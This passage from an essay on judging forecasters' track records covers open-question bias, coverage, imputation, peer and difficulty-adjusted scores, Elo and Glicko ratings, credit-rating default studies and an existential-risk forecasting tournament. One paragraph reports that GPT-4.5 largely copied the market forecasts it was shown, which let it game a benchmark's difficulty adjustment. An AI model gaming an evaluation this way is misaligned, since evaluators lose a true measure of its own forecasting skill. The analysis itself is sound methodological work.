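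*Nate Silver and predicting Trump* (Old Hickory's Weblog, 2016) quotes Silver's explanation that his early estimates of Trump's chances, unlike nearly every other forecast on FiveThirtyEight, were not based on a statistical model. He called them "subjective odds". A track record compiled from the site's models would leave these estimates out, even though Silver published them on the same site.

In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, Silver wrote that giving Trump a 2% or 5% chance had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Trump's win was 5 to 7.5 times as likely under the higher forecasts as under the 2% forecast, so it is only moderate evidence against the 2%. But the log score penalty would have been 3.9 for the 2% forecast, compared with about 2 for the higher ones.

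Wang (2016) argued in *Did data journalism lose* that the journalists under attack had mixed reporting with punditry. Readers can separate the two only if the forecaster labels each number as an official forecast or a remark when publishing it. A forecaster who decides afterwards which numbers were official can leave the misses out of the score by calling them remarks.

### The bias from open questions

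A record can mislead while some questions are still open, even when every question is clear and everyone answers it. This is because many questions, like Bright Line Watch's, can resolve as yes early but as no only at the deadline.

Suppose 100 five-year questions each have a correct forecast of 10%. If the events happen at a steady rate, about two occur in the first year. Those questions resolve as yes and the rest stay open, so someone who checks the resolved questions at that point finds that events given a 10% chance happened 100% of the time.

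The bias fades slowly on a site that keeps adding questions. The next table assumes that the site opens 100 such questions every January, each with a correct forecast of 10%.

| End of year | Resolved as yes | Resolved as no | Share of resolved questions that were yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 80 | 540 | 13% |

*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* encountered this problem with 41 questions about when AI milestones would be reached. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. This does not by itself show that AI was moving faster than they thought, because questions that resolve early are the first to enter the record. The author therefore checked how many of all 41 the community had expected to resolve by then. For example, the community had given four of them a 25% to 50% chance of resolving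 by that date, and one did, which is consistent with the forecasts.

The bias also makes it possible to guess some answers. Researchers often test AI forecasting systems on questions that have already resolved. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. A system can deduce from that cutoff that the answer is yes, because the question could not have resolved to no before 2036. At least 3.8% of that set, and at least 10% of another, had resolved early in this way.

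Some questions have the opposite bias. A question about whether a ceasefire will last until December can resolve as no at any time but as yes only when December arrives.

The simplest remedy is to score all questions with deadlines in the same period as one cohort, however early some of them resolved. In the example above, the first cohort has 10 events in 100 questions and correctly looks calibrated. Paleka and colleagues similarly recommend including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. The drawback is that a five-year question adds nothing to the score for five years.

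An analyst can get results sooner by treating each year of an open question as a separate one-year question. A steady 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% per year, so with 100 such questions, about 2.1 events are expected in the first year. About 98 questions then remain open for the second. Asking forecasters for their yearly probabilities is better than spreading the 10% evenly, because the risk may not be steady. An even spread would make a forecaster who expected most of the danger in the fifth year look wrong in every earlier year.

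Metaculus divides time much more finely. According to its *Scores FAQ*, it averages a forecaster's score over every moment from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Forecasters complain that this gives them small scores for being right, but without it they could raise their expected scores by forecasting dishonestly. Suppose the site scored one forecast per year and averaged only over the years before the question resolved. An early yes would then give the first year's forecast extra weight. Someone who believed the event had a 10% chance of happening within five years, with the same risk each year, would get the best expected score by forecasting about 21% in the first year.

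*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for AI forecasting systems, includes open questions copied from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Until a question resolved, it scored each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast. This lets every question count immediately, but it rewards agreement with the crowd until the question resolves. A forecaster who says 20% when the crowd says 1% receives a penalty of 0.036 until the event happens or the crowd comes to agree. For questions based on data series, the benchmark avoided the problem by asking about fixed dates between 7 days and 10 years ahead, so that yes and no answers become known at the same time.

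The bias from open questions makes forecasts look too low, but *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found that forecasters on Metaculus and another site, PredictionBook, tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. That bias can't explain the overestimate and may have made it look smaller than it was.

### Remedies for skipped questions

The most direct remedy for skipping is to publish coverage, the share of eligible questions, or of the time they were open, for which the forecaster had a forecast on record. A forecaster can raise coverage with little effort by answering easy questions or copying the crowd. Even high coverage can also leave out every rare event. If 10 of 1,000 questions resolve as yes and a forecaster has answered 95% of the questions, all 10 events could be among the 50 that the forecaster skipped. A record should therefore report coverage separately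 for the questions that resolved as yes.

Imputation means filling in a forecast for each skipped question. The system described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) gave every possible answer the same probability, which is 50% for a yes/no question. The resulting penalty is 0.25 whatever the outcome, about 25 times the expected penalty for a correct forecast of 1%, so it strongly discourages skipping. Forecasters can avoid it by entering any low number without thinking about the question.

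When a forecast was missing, ForecastBench filled in 50% for data questions and the crowd's forecast for questions from markets and forecasting sites. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they did not want to give an advantage to entrants who copied the numbers from the websites. A forecaster can exploit the rule by skipping all the questions on which the crowd knows more and receiving the crowd's score on them.

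A peer score compares forecasters who answered the same question. On Metaculus it is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's, signed so that higher is better. The peer scores on each question add up to zero, and anyone who skips a question gets zero for it. Metaculus tournaments add up the scores instead of averaging them, so even a small positive score on a question raises a forecaster's total.

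But copying the crowd helps here too, because its combined forecast is usually better than most of its members' forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen prove that, under the Brier score, entering the crowd's average forecast is never worse than leaving the question blank. Metaculus counters this by hiding the community prediction when a question first opens. A cheat could also enter bad forecasts from puppet accounts to make the real account look good by comparison.

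Difficulty adjustment allows comparisons between forecasters who answered different questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula that ForecastBench used:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger measure a question's difficulty by the Brier score of the market's forecast if the question comes from a market or forecasting site. For data questions, a statistical model estimates difficulty from how all the forecasters did. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) uses a simpler adjustment, subtracting the average score on each question and dividing by the standard deviation.

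The adjustment depends on indirect comparisons. The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and GPT-4.5, an AI model released in 2025, answered none of the same ones. Bastani and colleagues could compare the two only through other models that had questions in common with each. A forecaster can also game the method by copying market forecasts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts it had been shown, and it matched the market's number exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

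Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, calculated that someone who submitted the market prices they were shown would have scored 70.93 on ForecastBench in August 2026. On that scale, always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than 70.93. Dominus also found that the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the price is near 50%, so an entrant who could choose questions would gain by picking those.

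Suppose the crowd gives an event a 1% chance, and the event happens. The table compares three forecasters, assuming that nearly everyone else said 1% and that the average difficulty is 0.08.

| Method | Said 1% | Said 5% | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.98 | 0.90 | Left out |
| Brier score, 50% imputed | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Brier score, crowd's forecast imputed | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
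| Peer score (higher is better) | 0 | +161 | 0 |
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.08 | 0.002 | Left out |

In the last two rows, the forecaster who said 1% gets an average score because everyone made the same mistake. Both methods rank forecasters well, but they leave a miss shared by the whole crowd unscored. A site that uses them should also publish the crowd's unadjusted score.

### Two audits

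An auditor can measure how much annulled questions matter by scoring the record twice, first giving each annulled question the outcome that favors the forecast (the best case), then the opposite outcome (the worst case). Suppose a forecaster gave 2% to each of 200 questions, of which 3 resolved yes, 187 resolved no and 10 were annulled. The share of questions resolving yes would be 1.5% in the best case and 6.5% in the worst.

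| Treatment of the 10 annulled questions | Events | Frequency | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 of 190 | 1.6% | 0.016 |
| All scored as no | 3 of 200 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| All scored as yes | 13 of 200 | 6.5% | 0.063 |

The published score is close to the best case because, for rare events, leaving a question out has nearly the same effect as scoring it as no. The worst case is four times as bad. Reading the annulled questions usually narrows the range between the two. If nothing like the event happened in eight of the ten, at most 5 events occurred in 200 questions, and the worst Brier score falls to 0.024.

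Some annulled questions have no outcome to score. Metaculus annuls a question about what will happen if a bill passes when the bill fails, and neither bound should include that question. The bounds also can't replace the official score in a contest, since the site annulled the questions out of fairness to the people who answered them. Calculating the bounds requires the site to keep annulled questions and their forecasts visible. Bright Line Watch leaves annulled questions on its page "so the forecast record is complete".

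The second audit starts from events instead of questions, so it can find misses that no list of questions contains. The auditor chooses a class of events and a source that lists them, such as all bank failures above a certain size in a regulator's register. For each event, the auditor looks for a question that was open beforehand, a forecast by the person or group under review, and a resolution as yes. The first of these that is missing shows why the miss went unscored. In an audit of government restrictions on AI models, the June 2026 directive would have a question and a forecast but no resolution as yes.

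The share of events for which a scored forecast existed differs from the hit rate, which is the share of events that the forecaster predicted. If 20 banks failed and only 3 of the failures entered the forecaster's score, even excellent forecasts for those 3 are little evidence of how much warning a reader would have had of the other 17.

An audit of this kind covers only events that happened, so it runs into the forecaster's dilemma and can't be used to evaluate the probabilities. Hindsight also affects the search for missing questions. Paleka and colleagues studied questions that researchers had written from news reports after the fact. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. They estimated that over 90% of these questions were too specific for anyone to have asked in advance, though they acknowledged that this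 judgment was subjective.

The auditor should therefore choose a class of event before looking at the news, then check whether a question existed about that class rather than about the event's details. It also helps to audit some periods when no such event occurred. If forecasters had questions open about bank failures in years when no bank failed, those questions belong in the calibration check, even though a search that starts from events would never find them.

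### Who is responsible for an unasked question?

One sound objection to the second audit is that forecasters who answer questions set by others can't be blamed for failing to answer a question nobody asked. They made no forecast to score, and inventing one afterwards would be guesswork. They also get no credit for the countless unasked questions to which the answer turned out to be no.

The objection is weaker when forecasters choose their own questions. An institute that publishes a yearly list of risks decides what belongs on it, so an event missing from the list is evidence about the institute's judgment. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that no benchmark measures the work of deciding what to ask. The company offers this work to clients and therefore has a commercial interest in making the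 point, but none of the scores described so far measures that work.

Reviewers can test whether an omission was reasonable without relying on hindsight. The organizers could have asked the question if a similar event had happened before, if another site had the question open, or if they had rejected a proposal to ask it. In any of these cases, they are responsible for the miss. Otherwise, perhaps nobody could have been expected to think of the question.

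Blame also matters less to someone who uses the forecasts to prepare for disasters. A city that relies on a panel's warnings will be as unprepared for a flood the panel never discussed as for one it gave a 0.1% chance. To decide how much to rely on the panel, the city needs to know how often past floods came without any forecast, even if no forecaster was at fault.

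## What sports ratings and credit ratings teach about keeping a record

A chess player who loses a rated game can't leave it out of the record. The organizer reports the result, a formula fixed in advance changes both players' ratings, and the new ratings go on a public list. Credit rating agencies, which grade companies and governments by how likely they are to repay their debts, report each year how many borrowers in each grade failed to repay. Both systems have decades of results, and both have had trouble with rare events.

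### How an Elo rating becomes a forecast

The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for chess, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. Each player has a single number, and only the difference between two players' numbers matters. If A's rating is *R*ₐ and B's is *R*ᵦ, A's expected score is

*E* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, A's new rating is

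*R*ₐ + *K*(*S* − *E*)

where *S* is A's actual score and *K* sets how far one game can move a rating.

Suppose A has 1700 points, B has 1500, and *K* is 20. A's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. If A wins, A gains 4.8 points (20 × 0.24) and B loses 4.8. If B wins, B gains 15.2 points and A loses 15.2. If they draw, A loses 5.2 points, because a draw counts as 0.5, which is less than A's expected score.

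In a game without draws, the expected score is the probability of winning, so every rating gap implies a chance of an upset. For a 400-point gap, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 1 in 11, and for an 800-point gap, 1 ÷ (1 + 100), or 1 in 101. Elo used a normal curve, and FIDE, the world chess federation, still uses a table based on it. The two curves give these chances of an upset.

| Rating gap | Formula above | Normal curve |
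|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 36% |
| 200 | 24% | 24% |
| 400 | 9.1% (1 in 11) | 7.9% (1 in 13) |
| 800 | 0.99% (1 in 101) | 0.23% (1 in 430) |

Tests on evenly matched players would not distinguish the curves, but at a rating gap of 800 points their predictions for the weaker player differ by a factor of four. Statistical tests have found that weaker players do better than the normal curve predicts, which supports the higher figures.

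Each update moves the ratings in the direction that would have improved the game's log score, because the slope of that score with respect to a player's rating is proportional to *S* − *E*. After an upset across an 800-point gap, with *K* at 10, the winner gains 9.9 points and the loser loses 9.9. The gap shrinks to 780 points, and the implied chance of another upset rises from 1 in 101 to 1 in 90. When the favourite wins, the gap grows by only 0.2 points. If upsets happen as often as the formula predicts, these changes cancel out.

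### Where the chess scale goes wrong

For many years FIDE treated any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400. Its table gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.92 at that gap, so a top player, whose *K* is 10, gained at least 0.8 points for beating anyone, however weak. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) describes how this let leading players "farm" points from much weaker opponents. As a forecast, the rule never gave the weaker player an expected score below 8%, even when that was too high, and stronger players could exploit the error.

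FIDE ended the rule for players rated 2650 or higher, about 70 grandmasters, from October 1, 2025. Shortly afterwards, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura scored 5.5 out of 6 at a small Canadian tournament and lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). With *K* at 10, this loss means his expected score from the table was 5.84, or 97% of the maximum. If all six opponents were rated more than 400 points below him, his expected score under the old rule would have been only 5.52, and he would have lost 0.2 points. A player who scores 97% against such opponents would have gained about half a point per game under the old rule without playing any better.

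A rating scale can also drift even if it still ranks players correctly. In March 2024 FIDE raised the ratings of players below 2000 by 40% of their distance from 2000. *FIDE Adds Rating Points To More Than 300,000 Players* reports that the aim was to compress the scale without changing the order of players. The correction changed the ratings' calibration but not their discrimination. For example, a player on 1400 moved to 1640 and one on 1600 to 1760. The second still ranked higher, but the gap fell from 200 points to 120, which raised the implied chance of an upset from 24% to 33%.

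### Ratings that state their own uncertainty

A player who has played three games can have the same Elo rating as one who has played three thousand. The Elo system treats all ratings as equally precise, which Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, calls its fundamental weakness.

Chess organizations partly deal with the problem through provisional ratings, which are based on few games and change quickly. The US Chess Federation's *K* is roughly 800 divided by the number of games the rating is based on, including those in the current tournament. A player with five earlier games who plays five more has a *K* of 80, while one with 45 earlier games who plays five more has a *K* of 16. But the published rating is still a single number, so an opponent can't tell how much to trust it.

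Glickman's systems add a second number, the rating deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. *Glicko-Boost* explains that a player with a large deviation typically sees large rating changes, while that player's opponents see small ones, because beating someone of unknown strength is weak evidence. The deviation shrinks as a player plays more and grows during inactivity. According to ChessBio's *Glicko rating system*, many online chess servers start new accounts with a high deviation, so early results can change the rating widely until it settles near the player's level.

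Ignoring this uncertainty matters most for longshots. Suppose a new underdog is rated 800 points below the favourite, but the true gap is equally likely to be 500 or 1,100 points. The chance of an upset is 5.3% if the gap is 500 points and 0.18% if it is 1,100, which averages to 2.8%, or 1 in 36. A forecaster who used only the 800-point gap would say 1 in 101. That estimate is too low because the chance of an upset rises much more if the true gap is 300 points smaller than it falls if the gap is 300 points larger.

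When a forecaster takes a small probability, such as 1%, from a model whose inputs may be wrong, averaging over the possible inputs often gives a higher figure. A forecaster with a good record from a decade ago should have a wider margin of error than one who has answered questions every month since, just as a chess player should after years away from the game.

### FiveThirtyEight's sports record

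FiveThirtyEight had prediction models in every major sport until Nate Silver left in 2023, according to Front Office Sports. In 2019 the site published an evaluation of all its forecasts in sports and politics (FlowingData, *FiveThirtyEight evaluates their forecasts*, 2019).

Outsiders also tested the sports models. *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction* (Kovalchik, 2016) compared 11 published methods on 2,395 singles matches from the 2014 season. FiveThirtyEight's version of Elo came closest to beating the bookmakers' prices.

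*Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) reports a Brier score of 0.2346 for FiveThirtyEight's hockey forecasts, against 0.2675 for random numbers. The base rate is a better comparison. The forecast event happened in 53% of the games, so forecasting 53% every time would have scored 0.249. FiveThirtyEight's skill score against that baseline is about 6%, which is small but hard to improve on because hockey teams are usually close in strength.

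The paper also calculates how far FiveThirtyEight could have spread out its hockey forecasts while keeping a 95% probability of being calibrated. Even then, the forecasts would range only from 10% to 90%. A reader can use the record to check whether outcomes the site gave a 40% chance happened about 40% of the time, but not to check its 1% forecasts.

When a sports model does give low probabilities, the samples are small. In *Exploring the Tail Behavior of ESPN's Win Probability Model*, mrkaye97 (2023) found 64 games in which ESPN's model gave the home team less than a 5% chance at the start. The home team won four of them (6.25%). mrkaye97 attributes the apparent error to sample size, and the exact 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 15% supports that explanation. The model was well calibrated overall, but that result comes mostly from games with closer odds.

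The FiveThirtyEight record has since become hard to consult. Disney, which owned the site, closed it in March 2025, and links to its past projects soon redirected to an ABC News page. FlowingData's *Access FiveThirtyEight resources while they're still around* (2025) urged readers to download the datasets that remained on GitHub. In May 2026 the articles disappeared too. FlowingData's *FiveThirtyEight scrubbed from the internet* (2026) quotes Silver as saying he had approached Disney about buying what was left, partly to restore the archive, but the company turned him down.

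Copies survive at the Internet Archive, and the *New York Times* still has the articles from the years when it hosted the site. In *Disney erased FiveThirtyEight*, Silver says that new versions of the sports models are gradually returning on his own site, Silver Bulletin. But a new model's forecasts start a new record, and if the method has changed, the old calibration results are little evidence of how well calibrated the new model is. Silver also cites a Pew study in which almost 40% of a sample of links that worked in 2013 were dead ten years later. A forecaster who makes claims about 2035 should therefore deposit the forecasts somewhere that will outlast the publisher, and include the individual probabilities as well as the charts so that someone else can recalculate the scores.

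### One longshot win

Before the 2015–16 season, British bookmakers offered odds of 5,000 to 1 on Leicester City winning the English Premier League, and Leicester won. A bet at those odds breaks even on average when the chance of winning is 1 in 5,001, or about 0.02%. Many people took the result as proof that the odds had been absurd.

A single result can't prove that. Data Column's *The Right Amount of Wrong* (2024) makes the same point about a less extreme upset, when Duke's American football team beat Clemson after ESPN's model had given Clemson an 87.5% chance of winning.

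Leicester's title is still much stronger evidence against the bookmakers' odds than Duke's win is against ESPN's forecast. The title is ten times as likely under a 1 in 500 chance as under the bookmakers' odds, while Duke's win is only twice as likely under a 25% chance as under ESPN's 12.5%.

A proper test would count every club that bookmakers priced at 5,000 to 1, including the forgotten ones. Suppose there were ten such clubs in each of the Premier League's first 24 seasons, the last of which was 2015–16. If the prices were right, one of the ten would win in 0.2% of seasons, and the chance of at least one such win in 24 seasons would be about 5%. The exact 95% limits for one win in 24 seasons are 0.1% and 21% per season. The 0.2% implied by the bookmakers' price is just inside that range, but so is a chance a hundred times higher. Adding other leagues and sports would narrow the range,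 provided the analyst chose them without looking at who won.

A bookmaker's price is also an imperfect forecast, because it includes a profit margin and because a bookmaker who takes few bets on a hopeless club has little reason to work out whether its chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000. Prices usually overstate a longshot's chance, as they do on Kalshi. If that was true for Leicester, the bookmakers' own estimate was below 0.02%, and the result is stronger evidence against it.

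Surprises can also make a forecaster look good. In 2012 FiveThirtyEight's election model picked the winner in all 50 states, which made Silver famous. The chance of that was only about 3% according to the model, and Silver now says he was lucky. A calibration check has to count a 3% event as equally surprising whether it helps or hurts the forecaster's reputation.

### Default rates by grade

A credit rating is a letter grade, from AAA for the safest borrowers down to C for those close to default, and D for those that have defaulted. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and those below are speculative. A grade doesn't include a probability of default, so the agencies calculate a default rate for each grade afterwards. In its yearly default study, S&P groups all the companies that had a rating on January 1 by grade and calculates what share of each group defaulted by the end of the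 year.

Scoring a credit rating agency on its January 1 ratings tests opinions it gave in advance. S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) reports that 130 companies with a rating at the start of 2024 defaulted that year, and that 97 of them, or 75%, were in the lowest category, CCC/C. S&P Global Ratings also reports that 91.7% of the defaulters had a rating of CCC+ or below just before they defaulted. This figure is higher largely because of downgrades during the year. A downgrade a week before default raises the second percentage but gives investors little time to act.

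Both percentages cover only companies that defaulted, so an agency that rated every company CCC would score 100%. This is the forecaster's dilemma again, and measuring the default rate within each grade avoids it.

Even a careful study leaves some defaults out. S&P Global Ratings counted 145 defaults in 2024, but 15 of the defaulters had no rating on January 1 and so aren't included in the yearly rates. In its study of US companies, S&P explains that it leaves a company out of a year's default rate if it withdrew the company's rating before January 1 of that year. A company can lose its rating for a harmless reason, such as having paid off its debt, but also because it stopped giving S&P information, and companies that do that may be riskier than average.

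When an agency counts its reasons for withdrawing ratings, readers can better judge how much the withdrawals distort its default record. KBRA, a smaller US agency, assigned 48,123 ratings between 2011 and 2025 and lowered 153 of them, or 0.3%, to D (default). It withdrew 11,365 ratings over the same period and says that 91.6% of those withdrawals followed full repayment. That leaves 951 withdrawals for other reasons, about six times the number of defaults. Most of these borrowers probably didn't default, but if a fifth of them had, the number of defaults would more than double.

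Credit grades can rank borrowers well even when the default rate for each grade changes from year to year. Suppose that 1% of BB companies and 4% of B companies default in a calm year, and that 3% and 12% default in a recession. B companies are four times as risky as BB companies in both years, so the ranking is equally good. But a bank that set aside money based on the calm year's default rates would have only a third of what it needed in the recession. Agencies try to keep the business cycle from affecting the grades they assign, so they don't downgrade every company when the economy weakens. As a result, the default rate for each grade rises.

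The number of defaults changes from year to year even without a recession. S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that the global count fell from 153 in 2023 to 145 in 2024, then by another 19% in 2025. Anyone who turns a grade into a probability therefore needs to say which years the default rate comes from.

### AAA mortgage securities before 2008

The best-known failure of a rating scale involved bonds backed by home loans. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the payments in slices. The lowest slice took losses first, and the top slice lost money only after all the others were wiped out. Rating agencies gave most of the top slices AAA, the same grade they gave to a handful of the world's safest companies.

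The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Many of the downgraded securities still repaid most or all of the money, so the 83% does not measure how often investors lost money. But investors had bought AAA bonds expecting the rating to be very stable, and the downgrades show that Moody's ratings failed badly in that respect.

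Much of the error came from underestimating how likely the loans were to default together. Suppose a slice loses money only if at least 20 of 100 loans default, and each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the loans are independent, the slice has about a 1 in 10 million chance of a loss. Now suppose house prices fall in one year out of ten, and each loan has a 23% chance of defaulting in that year and a 3% chance in the other nine. The average is still 5%, but the slice's chance of a loss is now about 8%.

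A track record from the nine good years would have made matters worse. It would have shown loans defaulting at 3%, below the expected 5%, and no losses on the top slices. Thousands of clean records would have looked like strong evidence, even though they all depended on house prices.

### Estimating a default rate without any defaults

Some groups of borrowers go years without a default. The financial-services edition of S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) found no defaults in the insurance sector for four years in a row. A bank that lends to insurers can't assume from this record that the risk of default is zero.

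*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposed a method that *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) describes as widely used. Like the rule of three, the method takes the highest default rate that a record without defaults doesn't rule out, but it also uses the ranking of borrowers.

In their example a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, and nobody defaults in a year. Pluto and Tasche assume that the bank has ranked the grades correctly, so A's default rate is no higher than B's, and B's is no higher than C's. The most cautious assumption about A that fits this ranking is that all three rates are equal. In that case all 800 borrowers are evidence about A, and the upper limit is

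1 − (1 − γ)^(1/800)

where γ is the confidence level, such as 95%. The same reasoning lets B use the 700 borrowers in B and C. C can use only its own 300, since the ranking puts no ceiling on the worst grade.

| Grade | Borrowers used | Limit at 50% confidence | Limit at 95% confidence | Limit at 95%, correlated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.09% | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| B | 700 | 0.10% | 0.43% | 1.45% |
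| C | 300 | 0.23% | 0.99% | 2.78% |

Grade A would have a limit of 2.95% at 95% confidence if the limit were based only on its own 100 borrowers. Pooling the grades cuts this to an eighth, but the whole reduction depends on the ranking being right. If grade A contains borrowers who are riskier than those in C, the reduced limit is worthless.

The last column drops the assumption that borrowers default independently. Pluto and Tasche use a model in which each borrower's finances depend partly on a shared factor, such as the state of the economy, with a correlation of 12%. The limits roughly triple, because a year without defaults may simply mean the economy did well.

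The method also works with a few defaults. If two B borrowers and one C borrower default, the 95% limit for A rises from 0.37% to 0.97%, assuming independence, even though no A borrower defaulted. If B had two defaults and C had none, C's limit could fall below B's, contradicting the ranking. Pluto and Tasche suggest first checking that the ranking is sound, then adding imaginary defaults to C until the limits are in the right order.

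The bank still has to choose a confidence level. For grade A without defaults, the limit runs from 0.09% at 50% confidence to 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche think that levels below 95% are more suitable for an estimate, but their argument rests on intuition. Tasche's *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) offers an alternative that requires a prior instead of a confidence level.

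A forecaster with no events on record can use the same method. If they sorted 800 past questions into three classes of risk and none of the questions resolved as yes, they can report an upper limit on the probability of a yes in each class instead of claiming that their lowest forecasts were right. The limits would show how much of that claim is supported by the record and how much depends on trusting the ranking.

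### What carries over to other forecasts

The most useful habit to copy is deciding in advance which cases count. A chess federation scores every rated game, and S&P's yearly rates cover every company with a rating on January 1. A forecasting group could likewise publish a list of questions each January with a probability for each, then report on the whole list in December and explain why it withdrew any questions. It could also publish the date of each change to its rules. FIDE changed its 400-point rule three times between January 2022 and October 2025, and *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* could set out the wording for each period because the dates were public.

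Forecasters of rare events can also update their estimates automatically, as sports ratings do. A formula chosen beforehand prevents them from treating each miss as a special case, but it changes the estimates for longshots slowly. When the favourite is rated 800 points higher, a hundred wins in a row lower the implied chance of an upset only from 1 in 101 to about 1 in 113. Forecasters will therefore usually have to supplement the formula with other evidence, such as near misses, and should record those adjustments separately so that readers can score the forecasts with and without them.

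Forecasters can publish their uncertainty with little effort. One who says 1% could add that the figure comes from two past events in 200 cases, or from a model that nobody has tested at such low probabilities. Glicko's deviation also shows how to handle age, since it widens automatically as a record gets older, and nobody has to decide when the record is out of date.

Publishing a track record works best when the forecaster has no say in it. US rules require registered rating agencies to disclose default statistics every year, even after a bad one. FiveThirtyEight reviewed its forecasts voluntarily, and its owner was free to take the results offline.

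Forecasters of rare events don't have the large supply of similar contests that sports provide. Kovalchik had 2,395 tennis matches from one season. Nobody can collect that many financial crises, and crises differ from one another far more than tennis matches do. Sports also produce few extreme probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep results uncertain, so even the best team against the worst may be only a 90% favourite, while an easy question in geopolitics can be 99% certain or more. Large samples of games therefore mainly test forecasts in the middle of the probability scale.

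Outcomes in sport are unusually clear. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the players sign a record of the result. Credit defaults are harder to define. Nearly 60% of the defaults S&P counted in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling company persuades its lenders to accept less than it promised them. S&P counts these as defaults even though the company may never miss a payment. An agency that counted only missed payments would report far fewer defaults for the same companies in the same year, which would make its grades look safer.

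## Whether a record on common events supports forecasts of rare ones

Suppose a forecaster has answered 400 questions about elections, interest rates and wars, and has scored well. The forecaster then gives a 0.5% chance that an AI system will cause a major disaster within five years. Nobody has a record of such disasters to compare the number with, so supporters point to the 400 questions instead. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

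1. The forecaster was accurate on ordinary questions.
2. The skill behind that accuracy carries over to rare disasters.
3. Therefore the 0.5% forecast deserves trust.

Scores and calibration checks can establish the first premise, but the second is harder, partly because ordinary questions seldom test small probabilities. Suppose the forecaster gave 1% to 60 of the 400 questions, and none of those 60 events happened. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, and the record contains no forecasts as low as 0.5%. Methods that work on elections may also fail on a new subject. An election forecaster can start from dozens of past elections, while someone forecasting an AI disaster has to decide what, if anything, counts as a comparable case.

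### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Researchers can examine the second premise by asking the same people about both ordinary events and catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this from June to October 2022 in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity's survival, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions had resolved.

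The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

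But individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. As Finley's critics showed, always forecasting that nothing will happen scores well on such events. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

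Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where they reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
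| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result was almost four times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters'. All four outcomes depend on how fast AI improved between 2022 and 2025, so they are not independent. If they were, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If they count as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

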